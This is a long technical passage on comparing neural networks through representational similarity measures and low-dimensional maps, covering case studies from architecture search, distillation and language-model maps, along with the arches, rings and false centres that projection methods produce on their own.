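Williams and colleagues tested their metrics on NAS-Bench-101, a collection of 423,624 image classifier designs. Each design repeats a different cell, a small arrangement of operations, within the same overall skeleton. The designs are therefore more like points in a continuous range than like the four separate architectures of the recurrent networks.

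The researchers picked 2,000 network designs at random and compared them by Procrustes angle at each of five layers. They aligned the five resulting maps, coloured each network by its position at one layer, and kept that colour on the other maps. The colours stayed in much the same arrangement, so networks that were neighbours at one layer were usually neighbours at the others.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because each layer works on the output of the one before and the same cell appears throughout a network. The researchers also judged the agreement from the maps. They could have measured it directly by correlating the second-level matrices of two layers, then shuffling the networks to estimate the correlation expected by chance.

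The positions also predicted how accurately a network classified new images. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the networks, used 10% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 10%. Predictions were moderately good even from the early layers, including the first layer (the stem), which has the same design in every network.

The stem can differ systematically between designs only because of training, when error signals pass backwards through the rest of the network and adjust the stem's weights. Changing a later cell therefore changes the stem too. Systematic differences in the stem are good evidence that an architecture affects representations outside the part where the designs differ.

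A design that passes back weak error signals might leave its stem close to its random starting weights and also perform badly for other reasons, so the predictions are not evidence that a better stem makes a network more accurate. Measuring how far each stem moved from its starting weights would help test this explanation. The predictions apply to new networks from the same collection and may not work for a design with a different skeleton.

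Williams and colleagues themselves cite the recurrent networks as a reason for caution. They note that distances between representations may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses, and may better reflect how the network implements it.

### Does a student move towards its teacher?

Researchers can also use a map of networks to follow the effect of an intervention. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network instead of the correct labels. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether the student also takes on the teacher's inductive bias, meaning a design's tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others.

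In one experiment, convolutional networks (CNNs) and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) were trained on MNIST digits, then tested on digits that had been resized or shifted. MLPs connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. CNNs handle shifts well because they apply the same filters at every position.

| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN trained on labels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
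| MLP trained on labels | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| MLP taught by a CNN | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| MLP taught by an MLP | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| CNN taught by an MLP | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

Abnar and colleagues built the map from activations in the layer just before the output. For each network, they computed a table of dot products between its responses to every pair of inputs, then normalised the rows. They measured the similarity of two networks by taking the dot product of each pair of matching rows and averaging the results. They then used MDS to position the networks on the map based on these similarities.

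MLPs taught by a CNN lay closer to the CNNs than other MLPs did. CNNs taught by an MLP did not move towards the MLPs, and a teacher with the student's own architecture made little difference. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, as MLPs became more accurate with a CNN teacher and CNNs lost little accuracy with an MLP teacher. The researchers also mapped each network at successive points in training. The path of an MLP with a CNN teacher resembled the CNN's path more than that of an ordinary MLP, although the student had access only to the fully trained teacher's outputs.

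In a second experiment, LSTMs and transformers had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. This is difficult after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the verb must be plural although the nearest noun is singular. When the networks learned the task as part of predicting the next word, transformers taught by LSTMs ended up closer to the LSTMs than independently trained transformers were. When they learned to classify the verb directly, the only reported result is that the students moved away from independently trained networks of their own design, which does not necessarily mean that they moved towards their teachers.

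The similarity score uses dot products without centring, so a constant added to every activation can hide the differences between inputs. If normalising means scaling each row to length 1, adding 10 to every activation in networks A and C from the four-input example gives a score of 0.998, while their CKA stays at 0.22. Some movement towards the teacher is also likely in this layer because the student is trained to match the teacher's output, and only one set of weights separates the layer from that output. Finding the same movement in an earlier layer, measured with CKA, would be more convincing.

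Abnar and colleagues also have evidence, independent of the map, that distillation changes the solution. They took two MLPs that had started from the same weights and mixed their trained weights in different proportions. The mixtures had a much higher error than either network when both had learned from labels, but only a slightly higher error when both had learned from the same teacher. This shows that a teacher narrows the range of solutions a student reaches, but not that the solution is like a CNN's, because the weights of an MLP and a CNN cannot be mixed.

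### Pretrained models

Experiments like these keep the task and training data fixed. Researchers who compare models trained by others can't do this, because the models usually differ in design, data and training method at once.

*Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations is Reflected in Brain Responses* (2021) describes an MDS map that includes layers from several kinds of language model. The layers of models that read from left to right formed similar paths, which started near representations of the current word and ended fairly close to a representation of the next one. Models that read in both directions started near the middle of those paths. According to the paper, this difference may be an artefact of how the researchers extracted the layers, since they used a different method for each kind of model.

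More recently, Mishra and Lotter compared pathology models by their activations, using the final vector that each model produces for an image patch. Three of the models learned from images alone, using a method called DINOv2, and three learned from images paired with text. The researchers drew a tree diagram of the similarities instead of an MDS map.

Models trained with the same method did not always have similar representations. The most similar pair, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, were both trained with DINOv2. Virchow2 was also trained with DINOv2, but UNI2 was the pathology model it resembled least. UNI2 and Virchow2 use the same size of vision transformer, so neither the training method nor the basic architecture explains the difference. They were trained on slides from different hospitals, which may explain it, but no experiment has isolated this cause.

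The distances from a baseline DINOv2 model, trained on ordinary photographs, had correlations below 0.3 with those from five of the six pathology models. The correlation with the sixth, PLIP, was 0.503, higher than PLIP's average correlation with the other pathology models (0.448).

Part of the agreement between models may come from features of the slides that have little to do with disease. In the pathology models, two patches from the same slide were closer together than two patches from different slides in about 80 to 88% of comparisons (chance is 50%). Among patches from different slides, two with the same type of cancer were closer than two with different types in at most about 60% of comparisons. Making the staining more similar across images reduced the dependence on the slide by 5.5% to 20.5%, so colour accounts for some of it but not most.

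### Combining the layers of a network

A map based on one layer may miss differences elsewhere in the network. *From Layers to Networks* describes a way to combine several layers before comparing networks. Like CKA, the method uses activations, but it also uses random walks from diffusion geometry, the theory behind diffusion maps.

The method turns each layer's centred Gram matrix B into a table of probabilities by multiplying it by a constant α and adding 1/m to every entry, where m is the number of inputs. The constant is as large as possible without making any probability negative. For network A it is 0.1, and a random walk that starts at the cat then has these probabilities for its next step:

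| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A and C combined | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.205 |

In the last row, A and C are two layers of one network. Multiplying their tables gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The dog and the car are equally likely, as they would be in the square of network D. The final step is to compare the combined tables of two networks with CKA or a related score.

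This works for only a few layers, because each multiplication weakens the smaller contrasts more than the larger ones. Combining three layers identical to A would raise the ratio between its two contrasts from 9:1 to 729:1. With many layers, the probabilities also become nearly the same for every starting point.

In the paper's tests on BERT and SmolLM2 networks trained from different seeds, the version of CKA that combines layers had correlations with differences in accuracy of 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, compared with −0.06 and 0.48 for ordinary CKA. For two residual image networks, combining layers did worse than ordinary CKA. Each test compared only ten networks, and the best choice of layers varied between tests, so the gains may be smaller on new models. The paper doesn't map networks or test across architectures, but its scores could be a starting point for both.

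### Maps of language models based on outputs

Researchers often have no access to a commercial language model's activations. The data kernel perspective space, which *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) uses to analyse collections of models, needs only their outputs. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, give the steps:

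1. Send the same m queries to every model and collect r responses to each.
2. Use a separate embedding model to turn every response into a vector.
3. Average the r vectors for each query, which gives a table with one row per query for each model.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the tables of every two models and divide it by √m.
5. Apply classical MDS.

No rotation is necessary because one embedding model produces all the vectors, so the columns already match. The distances are exactly Euclidean, so PCA of the flattened tables gives the same map. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) divides by m instead of √m, which changes only the size of the map.

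Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their positions on the map contain sampling error. If the responses to a query have a total variance of γ, two identical models sampled r times per query will have an average squared distance of 2γ/r instead of 0. With γ = 1, they appear about 1.41 apart with one response per query, 0.45 with ten and 0.14 with a hundred. Acharyya and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the positions of n models given m queries. Its main term is proportional to n/√(mr), so quadrupling the number of responses per query halves that term.

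Averaging responses loses information that collecting more responses can't recover. If one model always gives a neutral answer and another alternates between two opposite answers, their average vectors may be the same. The map also depends on the embedding model, since an embedding model that responds strongly to tone or length could separate two models that give the same answers in different styles.

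*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) also compares outputs, but uses probabilities instead of written responses. The researchers gave 10,000 short texts to 1,018 models and recorded the log probability each model assigned to each text. This gives each model a vector of 10,000 numbers, and new models can be added without rerunning the others.

These vectors have a connection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If ℓᵢ(x) is the log-probability of text x under model i, then

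2 KL(i, j) ≈ the variance of ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x) over the texts.

If one model's log-probabilities are 5 higher than another's for half the texts and 5 lower for the rest, the variance of the differences is 25 and the estimated divergence is half that, 12.5. This approximation assumes that both models fit the texts well, so it is more reliable for similar models than for very different ones.

The researchers drew their map with t-SNE, so its long distances are unreliable. Capturing 90% of the variance took 42 dimensions, so two would have been far too few to preserve the distances. Models of the same type, such as Llama 2 or Mistral, tended to form groups, and models close together had similar performance. Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers made the map. They did not subtract each model's average log-probability from its vector, so models with very different averages can't be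 close neighbours. Similar benchmark scores are better evidence that nearby models perform alike, because the researchers did not use those scores to make the map.

Groups of this kind are not clear evidence about architecture, because many models of one type are modified copies of the same original. For example, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama 3 8B have Llama 3 in their names. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters is a more informative case. Its nearest neighbour was a DeepSeek model with a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its feed-forward units for each token. The estimated divergence between the two was 131, compared with 245 between the 7-billion-parameter model and its chat version, which share an architecture. In this case, further training for conversation changed the outputs more than a different architecture did.

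## Patterns that the projection produces by itself

A flat map can contain curves, rings and central points that are not in the original distances, mostly in two cases. Points that follow one another in a sequence, such as layers or training checkpoints, tend to bend into an arch. Points that are all about equally far apart tend to form a round cloud, in which some appear central. The mathematics of both cases is simple enough that one can predict the pattern before drawing the map.

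### How a path becomes an arch

Suppose a path visits five points in four steps of length 1, and every step is at right angles to the others. The points could be the representations at five successive layers, with each step changing the representation in a new direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points is the number of steps between them. Neighbours are 1 apart, and the two ends are √4 = 2 apart.

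Classical MDS of these distances gives the eigenvalues 2.618, 0.724, 0.382 and 0.276, so the first axis holds 65% of the variance and the second 18%. The coordinates are:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.97 |
| Second axis | 0.44 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.44 |

The first coordinate falls steadily along the path, while the second falls and then rises again, which makes an upside-down arch. The two ends have the same second coordinate, although they are the farthest-apart pair. The right angles have also disappeared, and the path on the map bends gently, with angles of 153, 117 and 153 degrees at the three inner points.

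The path bends because the distance between two points grows more slowly than the number of steps between them. Four steps of length 1 along a straight line would put the ends 4 apart. Here the ends are only 2 apart, and a flat map can bring them closer together by bending the line.

Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, solve the problem for any number of points m. Centring removes constant shifts, and apart from those, a simple matrix L reverses the effect of the centred Gram matrix B. Multiplying a list of values u by L gives, at every inner point t of the path,

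2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁.

If u is a cosine wave that advances by an angle θ at each point, a standard identity gives

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = (2 − 2cos θ) cos(θt).

L therefore only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector of L. It is also an eigenvector of B, with the reciprocal eigenvalue. The waves that also fit the two ends of the path have the values cos(πs(t − ½)/m) for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their eigenvalues are

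λₛ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πs/m)).

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because they change least from one point to the next. The slowest is half a wave, which gives the first axis. The next is one full wave, which gives the second axis its U shape.

The eigenvalues add up to (m² − 1)/6, which is 4 for five points. (The paper's formula for the share of variance in a finite path leaves out a factor of 3.) As the number of points grows, the share of variance on axis s approaches 6/(π²s²), or 61% for the first axis, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first twelve axes together account for 95%. A path that never uses the same direction twice can therefore look as if it had only a few dimensions.

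### Horseshoes in voting records

An arch can also appear when the points have an order that nobody recorded. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied 669 votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. For each pair among 401 members, they computed d, the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They then replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for similar members and levels off for dissimilar ones. Their three-dimensional MDS map had two arches, which they call horseshoes, one for each party.

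Multidimensional scaling can arrange legislators in a horseshoe when it maps them by their voting records. One model built to explain this shape assumes that members differ only in their position on a line from left to right. Each bill has a cut-point on the line, and members on one side of it vote for the bill while those on the other side vote against it. The map of these simulated votes is still a horseshoe, so the second axis of such a map does not necessarily represent a second political dimension.

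Each bill is a separate column in the voting record, and it adds to the squared distance between two members only if its cut-point lies between them. Moving along the line therefore takes one step in a new direction at each cut-point, much as in the five-point path.

The order along a horseshoe can still be informative. Diaconis and colleagues compared it with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, which scores members of Congress on 20 votes a year, and the two mostly agreed, except for some Republicans. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal position on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one, and the map placed them far apart.

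Distances that level off probably contribute to arches in maps of neural networks too. Linear CKA is never negative, so angular CKA cannot exceed 90 degrees. If neighbouring layers are 30 degrees apart, the first and last layers of a deep network can be at most three times as far apart as neighbours, however many layers lie between them.

### Training runs and random walks

A random walk takes each step in a random direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so the walk is a longer version of the five-point path. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that the walk's PCA projections are Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates at one rate horizontally and another vertically. The arch is the simplest of these curves. A simulated walk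 of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predictions.

In simulations by Moore and Ahmed, the first axis accounted for about 60% of the variance on average, regardless of how many dimensions the walk had, although the share varied more between walks with few dimensions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then applied PCA to the about 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during 150,000 training steps. In the middle of training, the projections strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance on the first axis, as expected if the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. The network was clearly learning, since it reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet. The arch is therefore no evidence of what the network learned, though its resemblance to a random walk doesn't mean that training is random. These are paths of weights rather than representations,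 but the calculation is the same for any path.

A count of principal components can mislead just as a picture can. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) searched for a single input vector that makes a fixed language model reproduce a given text. They lengthened the text one token at a time and adjusted the vector after each addition, so the successive vectors form a path. For Llama-3.1-8B, the texts reached about 1,440 tokens on average, and 83 components explained 99% of the variance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They describe such paths as low-dimensional, but by the formula above, a random walk with 1,440 equal steps needs only about 60 components to explain the same share of variance. The count of 83 therefore doesn't show that the paths are unusually simple.

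For SmolLM2-1.7B, the figures were 33 components and 335 tokens, while an equal-step walk of that length would need about 59 components. The path may need fewer because its steps are uneven, since a few long steps can hold most of the variance. Tarasov and colleagues do report that the paths alternate between runs of easy tokens and occasional hard ones. They also point out that the path is low-dimensional even though the set of vectors that would work is wide and high-dimensional.

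### When a turning point means something

The turning point of an arch can make it look as if something grew until halfway and then reversed. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) shows what it takes to justify that interpretation. It follows small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The researchers recorded each model's outputs at 2,203 checkpoints and applied PCA to all the models together.

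The second coordinate of many models reversed direction during training. The paper warns that a random walk would do this too, and interprets the reversal only because it coincided with the lowest error on problems from outside the training set, which was measured independently. The error was lowest at step 9,200 with 64 different training tasks and at step 34,400 with 512, and an artefact of PCA would not be expected to follow this shift.

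Evenly spaced checkpoints also produced fairly different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training. PCA gives every point the same weight, so adding checkpoints from one period gives the changes in that period more influence on the projection.

### What this implies for maps of layers

*The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes people making the same mistake with layers. They read the arch in graphs of activations as two behaviours, one that develops steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The five-point path produces the same picture, although nothing about its middle point is special.

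Lange and colleagues measured right-angled turns in their layer paths, which suggests that the paths are similar to this example, though they did not test this. If the seven network stages in their angle measurements were joined by equal steps, all at right angles to one another, the first two axes would account for 63% and 17% of the variance and the path would form an arch.

To find out whether a layer path keeps moving in new directions, one has to look at the distances between layers that are far apart in the network. Right angles between successive steps are not enough, because a walk around the edge of a square turns at a right angle at every corner but ends where it began.

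### Oscillations that are not in the data

Neuroscientists have a related problem with recordings that change smoothly over time, because PCA finds wave-like components in them even when they contain no oscillation. Shinn (2023) called these "phantom oscillations". *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, adds that many different data sets can share the same principal components, so the components alone cannot identify what produced them.

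Small differences in timing are sufficient. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i does so with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bell. Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. With them, PCA needs another that resembles z′, which rises above zero and then falls below it like one cycle of a wave. A reader could take this for a second process, when the neurons merely respond at slightly different times. Units of a recurrent network that respond one after another could produce the same effect.

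### Testing an arch

The most direct test is to simulate random walks:

1. Measure the length of each step in the real path.
2. Generate a walk with the same step lengths in random directions, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units.
3. Draw its map in the same way as the real one, and record the share of each axis and the position of the turning point.
4. Repeat this many times, and see whether the real path falls outside the range of the simulated ones.

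If each point is a whole layer, the path runs through the space of Gram matrices, so the simulated steps must be random changes to Gram matrices. In a similar approach from economics, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* compares the variance shares of a real data set with those of simulated data that have no common factors but change about as smoothly over time.

Plotting squared distance against the number of steps between two points can also help distinguish a random walk from other kinds of path. The average squared distance rises in a straight line for a high-dimensional random walk, curves upwards if the path keeps a consistent direction, and levels off if the path stays within a limited region. Moore and Ahmed made this plot for the evolution of an influenza virus. The data rose roughly in a straight line, and simulations suggested that a random walk in fewer than ten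 dimensions was unlikely to have produced them.

When coordinates are available, one can fit the PCA axes to the first half of the path and measure how much variance they explain in the second half. For a simulated walk in 100 dimensions, the dominance of the first axis largely disappeared in the second half, because the later steps did not tend to follow the earlier directions.

A simpler check is to redraw the map using only some of the layers. Buja and Swayne (2002), in *Visualization Methodology for Multidimensional Scaling*, recommend running MDS on subsets of the points as a general diagnostic, and it works well here. For a random walk through 24 layers with equal steps, the map turns around near layer 12. With only the first 16 layers, it turns near layer 8. A turn caused by a real change at layer 12 should stay there.

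Other plausible checks fail:

- Shuffling the order of the layers does nothing, because MDS does not use the order.
- Shuffling each unit's values separately across layers or checkpoints, much as a comment on *The purposeful drunkard* proposes, destroys the smoothness of the path. A real path will then differ from the shuffled ones, but so will any random walk.
- Predicting distances that were left out of the map can also mislead. Moore and Ahmed fitted maps to 90% of the distances from a simulated 100-dimensional walk and predicted the rest. Maps with up to 20 dimensions did no better than a flat one.
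- Non-metric scaling removes the arch without solving the problem. The distances in the five-point path are 1, √2, √3 and 2, which have the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The points therefore fit on a straight line with zero stress, and the path appears to have one dimension instead of four.

### Points that are all equally far apart

The random walk has a close relative in which each step also pulls the point back towards the origin:

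xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + random step.

With α = 0, this is an ordinary random walk. With α = 1, each point is independent of the one before, and the arch disappears. The problem is then that independent points in many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, as in the earlier example of crowded distances.

For n points at distance 1 from one another, B has n − 1 eigenvalues of ½ and one of 0. Any two axes with nonzero eigenvalues account for 2/(n − 1) of the variance, which is 22% for 10 networks and 2% for 100. Because the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, which of these axes the software plots is arbitrary.

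Four equidistant networks form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Their two-dimensional map depends on the direction from which the tetrahedron is viewed. The corners make a square from one direction, and a triangle with a point in the middle from directly above a corner. Both are valid classical scaling maps and each keeps 67% of the variance, but the triangle makes one network look central and the other three look like variants of it.

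Networks that differ only in their random seed are likely to be almost equally far apart, because there is no reason for any pair to be closer than another. Their measured distances will differ slightly by chance, and those small differences determine which networks appear in the middle of the projection.

Stress-based scaling can create a false centre even without such differences. If eight networks are all a distance of 1 from each other, arranging them in a regular ring gives a normalised stress of 0.312 at the best size. Placing seven in a ring and one at its centre gives 0.308, so minimising stress favours the map with a centre. There, the central network is 0.67 from each of the others, while distances between networks on the ring range from 0.58 to 1.31. Which network ends up in the centre depends only on the starting positions.

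### Rings from squared distances

With many points, the shape of the map depends on what the algorithm minimises. Hughes and Lowe, in *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, drew 1,000 random points from cubes with 5, 10, 30 and 100 dimensions. They mapped each set 50 times from different starting positions and kept the best result. Minimising ordinary stress gave round clouds without false rings or clusters. Minimising SSTRESS, a variant that compares squared distances, pushed the points into a ring. The ring was already clear with 10 dimensions and became stronger with more.

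A short calculation explains the ring. Let D be the common distance between the original points, and let s be a map point's squared distance from the centre of the map, with average s̄. If there are many points and the map spreads equally in both directions, the average squared error is

(D² − 2s̄)² + 2s̄² + 2 × (the variance of s).

The variance is zero only if every point is equally far from the centre, so the best map is a ring. The rest of the expression is smallest when s̄ = D²/3, which gives a radius of 0.58D. An empty middle on such a map therefore doesn't mean intermediate networks are missing. Some statistical software uses SSTRESS by default or offers it as an option, so researchers should report which version of stress they minimised.

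### Testing centres and clusters

The simplest way to check whether a network is really central is to use the full distance matrix. A central network has a smaller average distance to the others than they have to one another. For the eight equidistant networks, every average is 1, so none is central.

The original distance matrix can also be used to test a claimed cluster. On a classical map of 100 equidistant networks, a typical distance shrinks to √(2/99), or 14%, of its true length, and some pairs nearly coincide by accident. The clustering index of Mehrer and colleagues uses the original distances, so it would be 0 for any grouping of these networks. With real data, a group chosen because it looks tight will usually have slightly short distances by chance, so it is safer to choose the groups using half of the inputs and compute the index from the other half.

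Shuffling the inputs separately in each network, as for the stress baseline, can also reveal a false centre caused by the similarity score rather than the projection. For example, with random activations for 1,000 inputs, the earlier formula for the bias of CKA gives 0.50 for two wide networks (1,000 units each), 0.21 for a wide and a narrow one (100 units), and 0.09 for two narrow ones. The corresponding angles are 60, 78 and 85 degrees, so the wide networks gather in the middle although all the networks are unrelated. A centre that remains after shuffling is therefore not evidence of shared representations.

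Bootstrapping tests whether a pattern depends on the particular inputs. The researcher draws a new sample from the original inputs, with repeats allowed, recomputes all the distances between networks, and aligns the new map with the old one. A network that is central on one map and peripheral on the next has no reliable position. Two copies of one photograph are at distance 0 in every network, so repeated inputs make the networks look more alike. The researcher can avoid this by leaving out pairs of identical inputs or by drawing smaller samples without repeats. When many more inputs are available, fresh samples are better. Lange and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 photographs from their test set to check that their distances and angles were stable.

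A stable pattern can still be an artefact of the projection. The five-point path would produce the same arch in every sample, because its distances are those of a path with right-angled steps. Bootstrapping can rule out that the arch is an accident of which inputs were sampled, but only a comparison with simulated paths can show whether it needs any further explanation.

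## Networks that compute the same thing but lie far apart

Two networks can be far apart in an accurate second-level matrix and still compute the same function. The recurrent networks with shared fixed points were one example. This can also happen because the inputs have a symmetry, because the weights leave the hidden layer free to vary, or because some features account for much more of the variance than others.

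### A circle covered by four units

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give a very small example. The inputs are directions on a circle, and four rectified linear units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The first unit prefers the direction φ, and changing φ turns all four preferences together. The activations are:

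| Input | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| up | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| left | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| down | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A readout recovers the input by multiplying each activation by an arrow of length 1 in that unit's preferred direction and adding up the results. With φ = 45°, the input "right" activates the units that prefer 45° and 315°. The vertical parts of their scaled arrows cancel, leaving an arrow of length 1 pointing right. This works for every input and every φ because subtracting the activations of two units with opposite preferences gives the input's component along their shared axis, and the components along two perpendicular axes determine the input.

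The distances do depend on φ. The dot product between the responses to two neighbouring inputs, such as right and up, is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 at φ = 0° to ½ at 45°. For opposite inputs it is always 0. Every response has length 1, so the squared distance between two responses is 2 minus twice their dot product. At φ = 0° all six distances are √2, and the four responses form a regular tetrahedron. At 45° the responses to neighbouring inputs are 1 apart and those to opposite inputs are √2 apart, so they form a square, which no rotation can turn into a tetrahedron. The CKA between the two representations is √(2/3), or 0.82, so a map based on angular CKA would put them 35 degrees apart.

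A map of the inputs can hide this change. The eigenvalues for classical MDS are 1, 1 and 1 − 2 sin φ cos φ, and only the third depends on φ. For any φ between 0° and 90°, the flat map is therefore the same square, although the share of variance it explains varies from 67% to 100%. (At exactly 0° the choice of axes is arbitrary, as for any equidistant points.)

RSA can also miss the change. With these four inputs, the distances for any two values of φ between 0° and 90° have a Pearson correlation of 1, because at each φ all neighbouring pairs have one distance and all opposite pairs have another. With eight evenly spaced inputs, the correlation between φ = 0° and φ = 45° is 0.71.

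### When the offset is irrelevant

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the offset does not affect performance if rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged and the correct output either rotates with the input or stays the same. In that case, for every readout of the original network, the shifted network has one with the same average error. A task in which particular directions matter, such as telling a 6 from a 9, does not meet the second condition.

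The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity of inputs 90 degrees apart varies with φ over a range of

(2/n) tan(π/n).

This is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.025 for 16. The effect can remain substantial even with many units if each responds to a narrower range of directions.

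Training can also leave a wide network with few distinct units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, with 15 hidden units on two-dimensional random data. When they updated the weights after every example, the units lined up in four perpendicular directions. These directions kept turning as training continued, and the similarities changed with them. With batches of 100 examples, the units did not line up, but adding a penalty on activations left only four active. Different runs ended with different offsets.

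They found the same effect with images. They rotated one handwritten Japanese character to 180 angles and trained 1,000 autoencoders on the resulting images, each from different starting weights. Among networks with 15 active units, the size of a network's offset had a correlation of 0.76 with how similarly the network represented two images 25 degrees apart, but only 0.03 with its reconstruction error. The CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91, or −0.56 if the responses were not first scaled to the same length. A map of these networks would therefore separate them largely by offset, which had no clear effect on how well they did their task.

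The evidence from standard image models is weaker. In ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, CKA changed when the researchers compared a model's responses to the rotated character with the same responses starting from a different angle. These models learned from photographs that are usually upright, so the change in angle may matter for what they do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present the result only as proof that the effect can occur in such models.

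They also stress that sensitivity to the offset is not always a fault. At φ = 0° each of the four inputs activates one unit, and at 45° each activates two. A researcher studying how individual units divide up the inputs would want a measure that detects this difference, but someone asking whether two networks can do the same task would not want one.

If researchers know the symmetry, they can remove its effect by rotating the inputs to one network through every angle and keeping the best match. In the example with eight inputs, pairing each input with the one 45 degrees further round restores the correlation to 1. But researchers often don't know all the symmetries of their data.

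### Linear networks with arbitrary hidden layers

The distances can vary much more freely when the weights are under few constraints. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. The first layer turns the input x into W₁x, and the second turns that into W₂W₁x, so the output depends only on the product W₂W₁. The second layer can therefore undo any invertible change to the hidden layer, as with networks A and C from the running example.

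Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible, and found that the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one demonstration, a network learned where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). The researchers then found weights that still solved the task but made the activation matrix, drawn as an image, a picture of an elephant. With these weights, the network's similarity matrix reflected the elephant instead of the hierarchy.

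They also moved networks at random among the solutions to a small task. The RSA correlations between pairs of unconstrained networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

Activation functions do not remove this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 rectified linear units on MNIST digits and adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

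### Conditions that fix the distances

The distances become unique if the network also has to keep certain quantities small. Braun and colleagues identify two such conditions for linear networks:

- The sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights is as small as possible. The distances then depend only on the task's inputs and correct outputs, and in the hierarchy example they reflected the hierarchy.
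- The sum of all squared weights is as small as possible. The distances are again unique, but they reflect a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

The running example illustrates the first condition. Suppose a readout must output ±½ for size and ±½ for kind. After centring, it can produce these outputs exactly from A, C or the square network D. The squared activations and squared readout weights add up to 11.1 for A and for C, but only 4 for D, which is the lowest possible total. Any other network that reaches 4 is a rotation or reflection of D, so it has the same distances.

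The distances in two networks that satisfy different conditions are guaranteed to match only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The first condition also makes a network as robust as possible to random errors in its weights. Errors in the readout weights do more harm when the activations are large, and errors in the first layer do more harm when the readout weights are large. Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither determines the distances.

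In the MNIST experiments, Braun and colleagues changed the hidden layer without changing the output, for example by adding units that the readout ignores. The altered networks classified new images equally well but lost accuracy faster under weight noise. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes because the errors partly averaged out across the copies.

The elephants therefore show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Weight decay, a common training penalty, directly discourages large squared weights, and training from small starting weights tends to have a similar effect. This may be one reason networks trained from different seeds resemble each other as much as they do.

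However, these conditions do not solve the problem of the circle. The four units have the same sum of squared weights and the same sum of squared activations for every φ. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, random errors in the weights also do the same average harm at every φ. The uniqueness result applies to linear networks. With an activation function, several solutions can meet the conditions equally well but have different distances.

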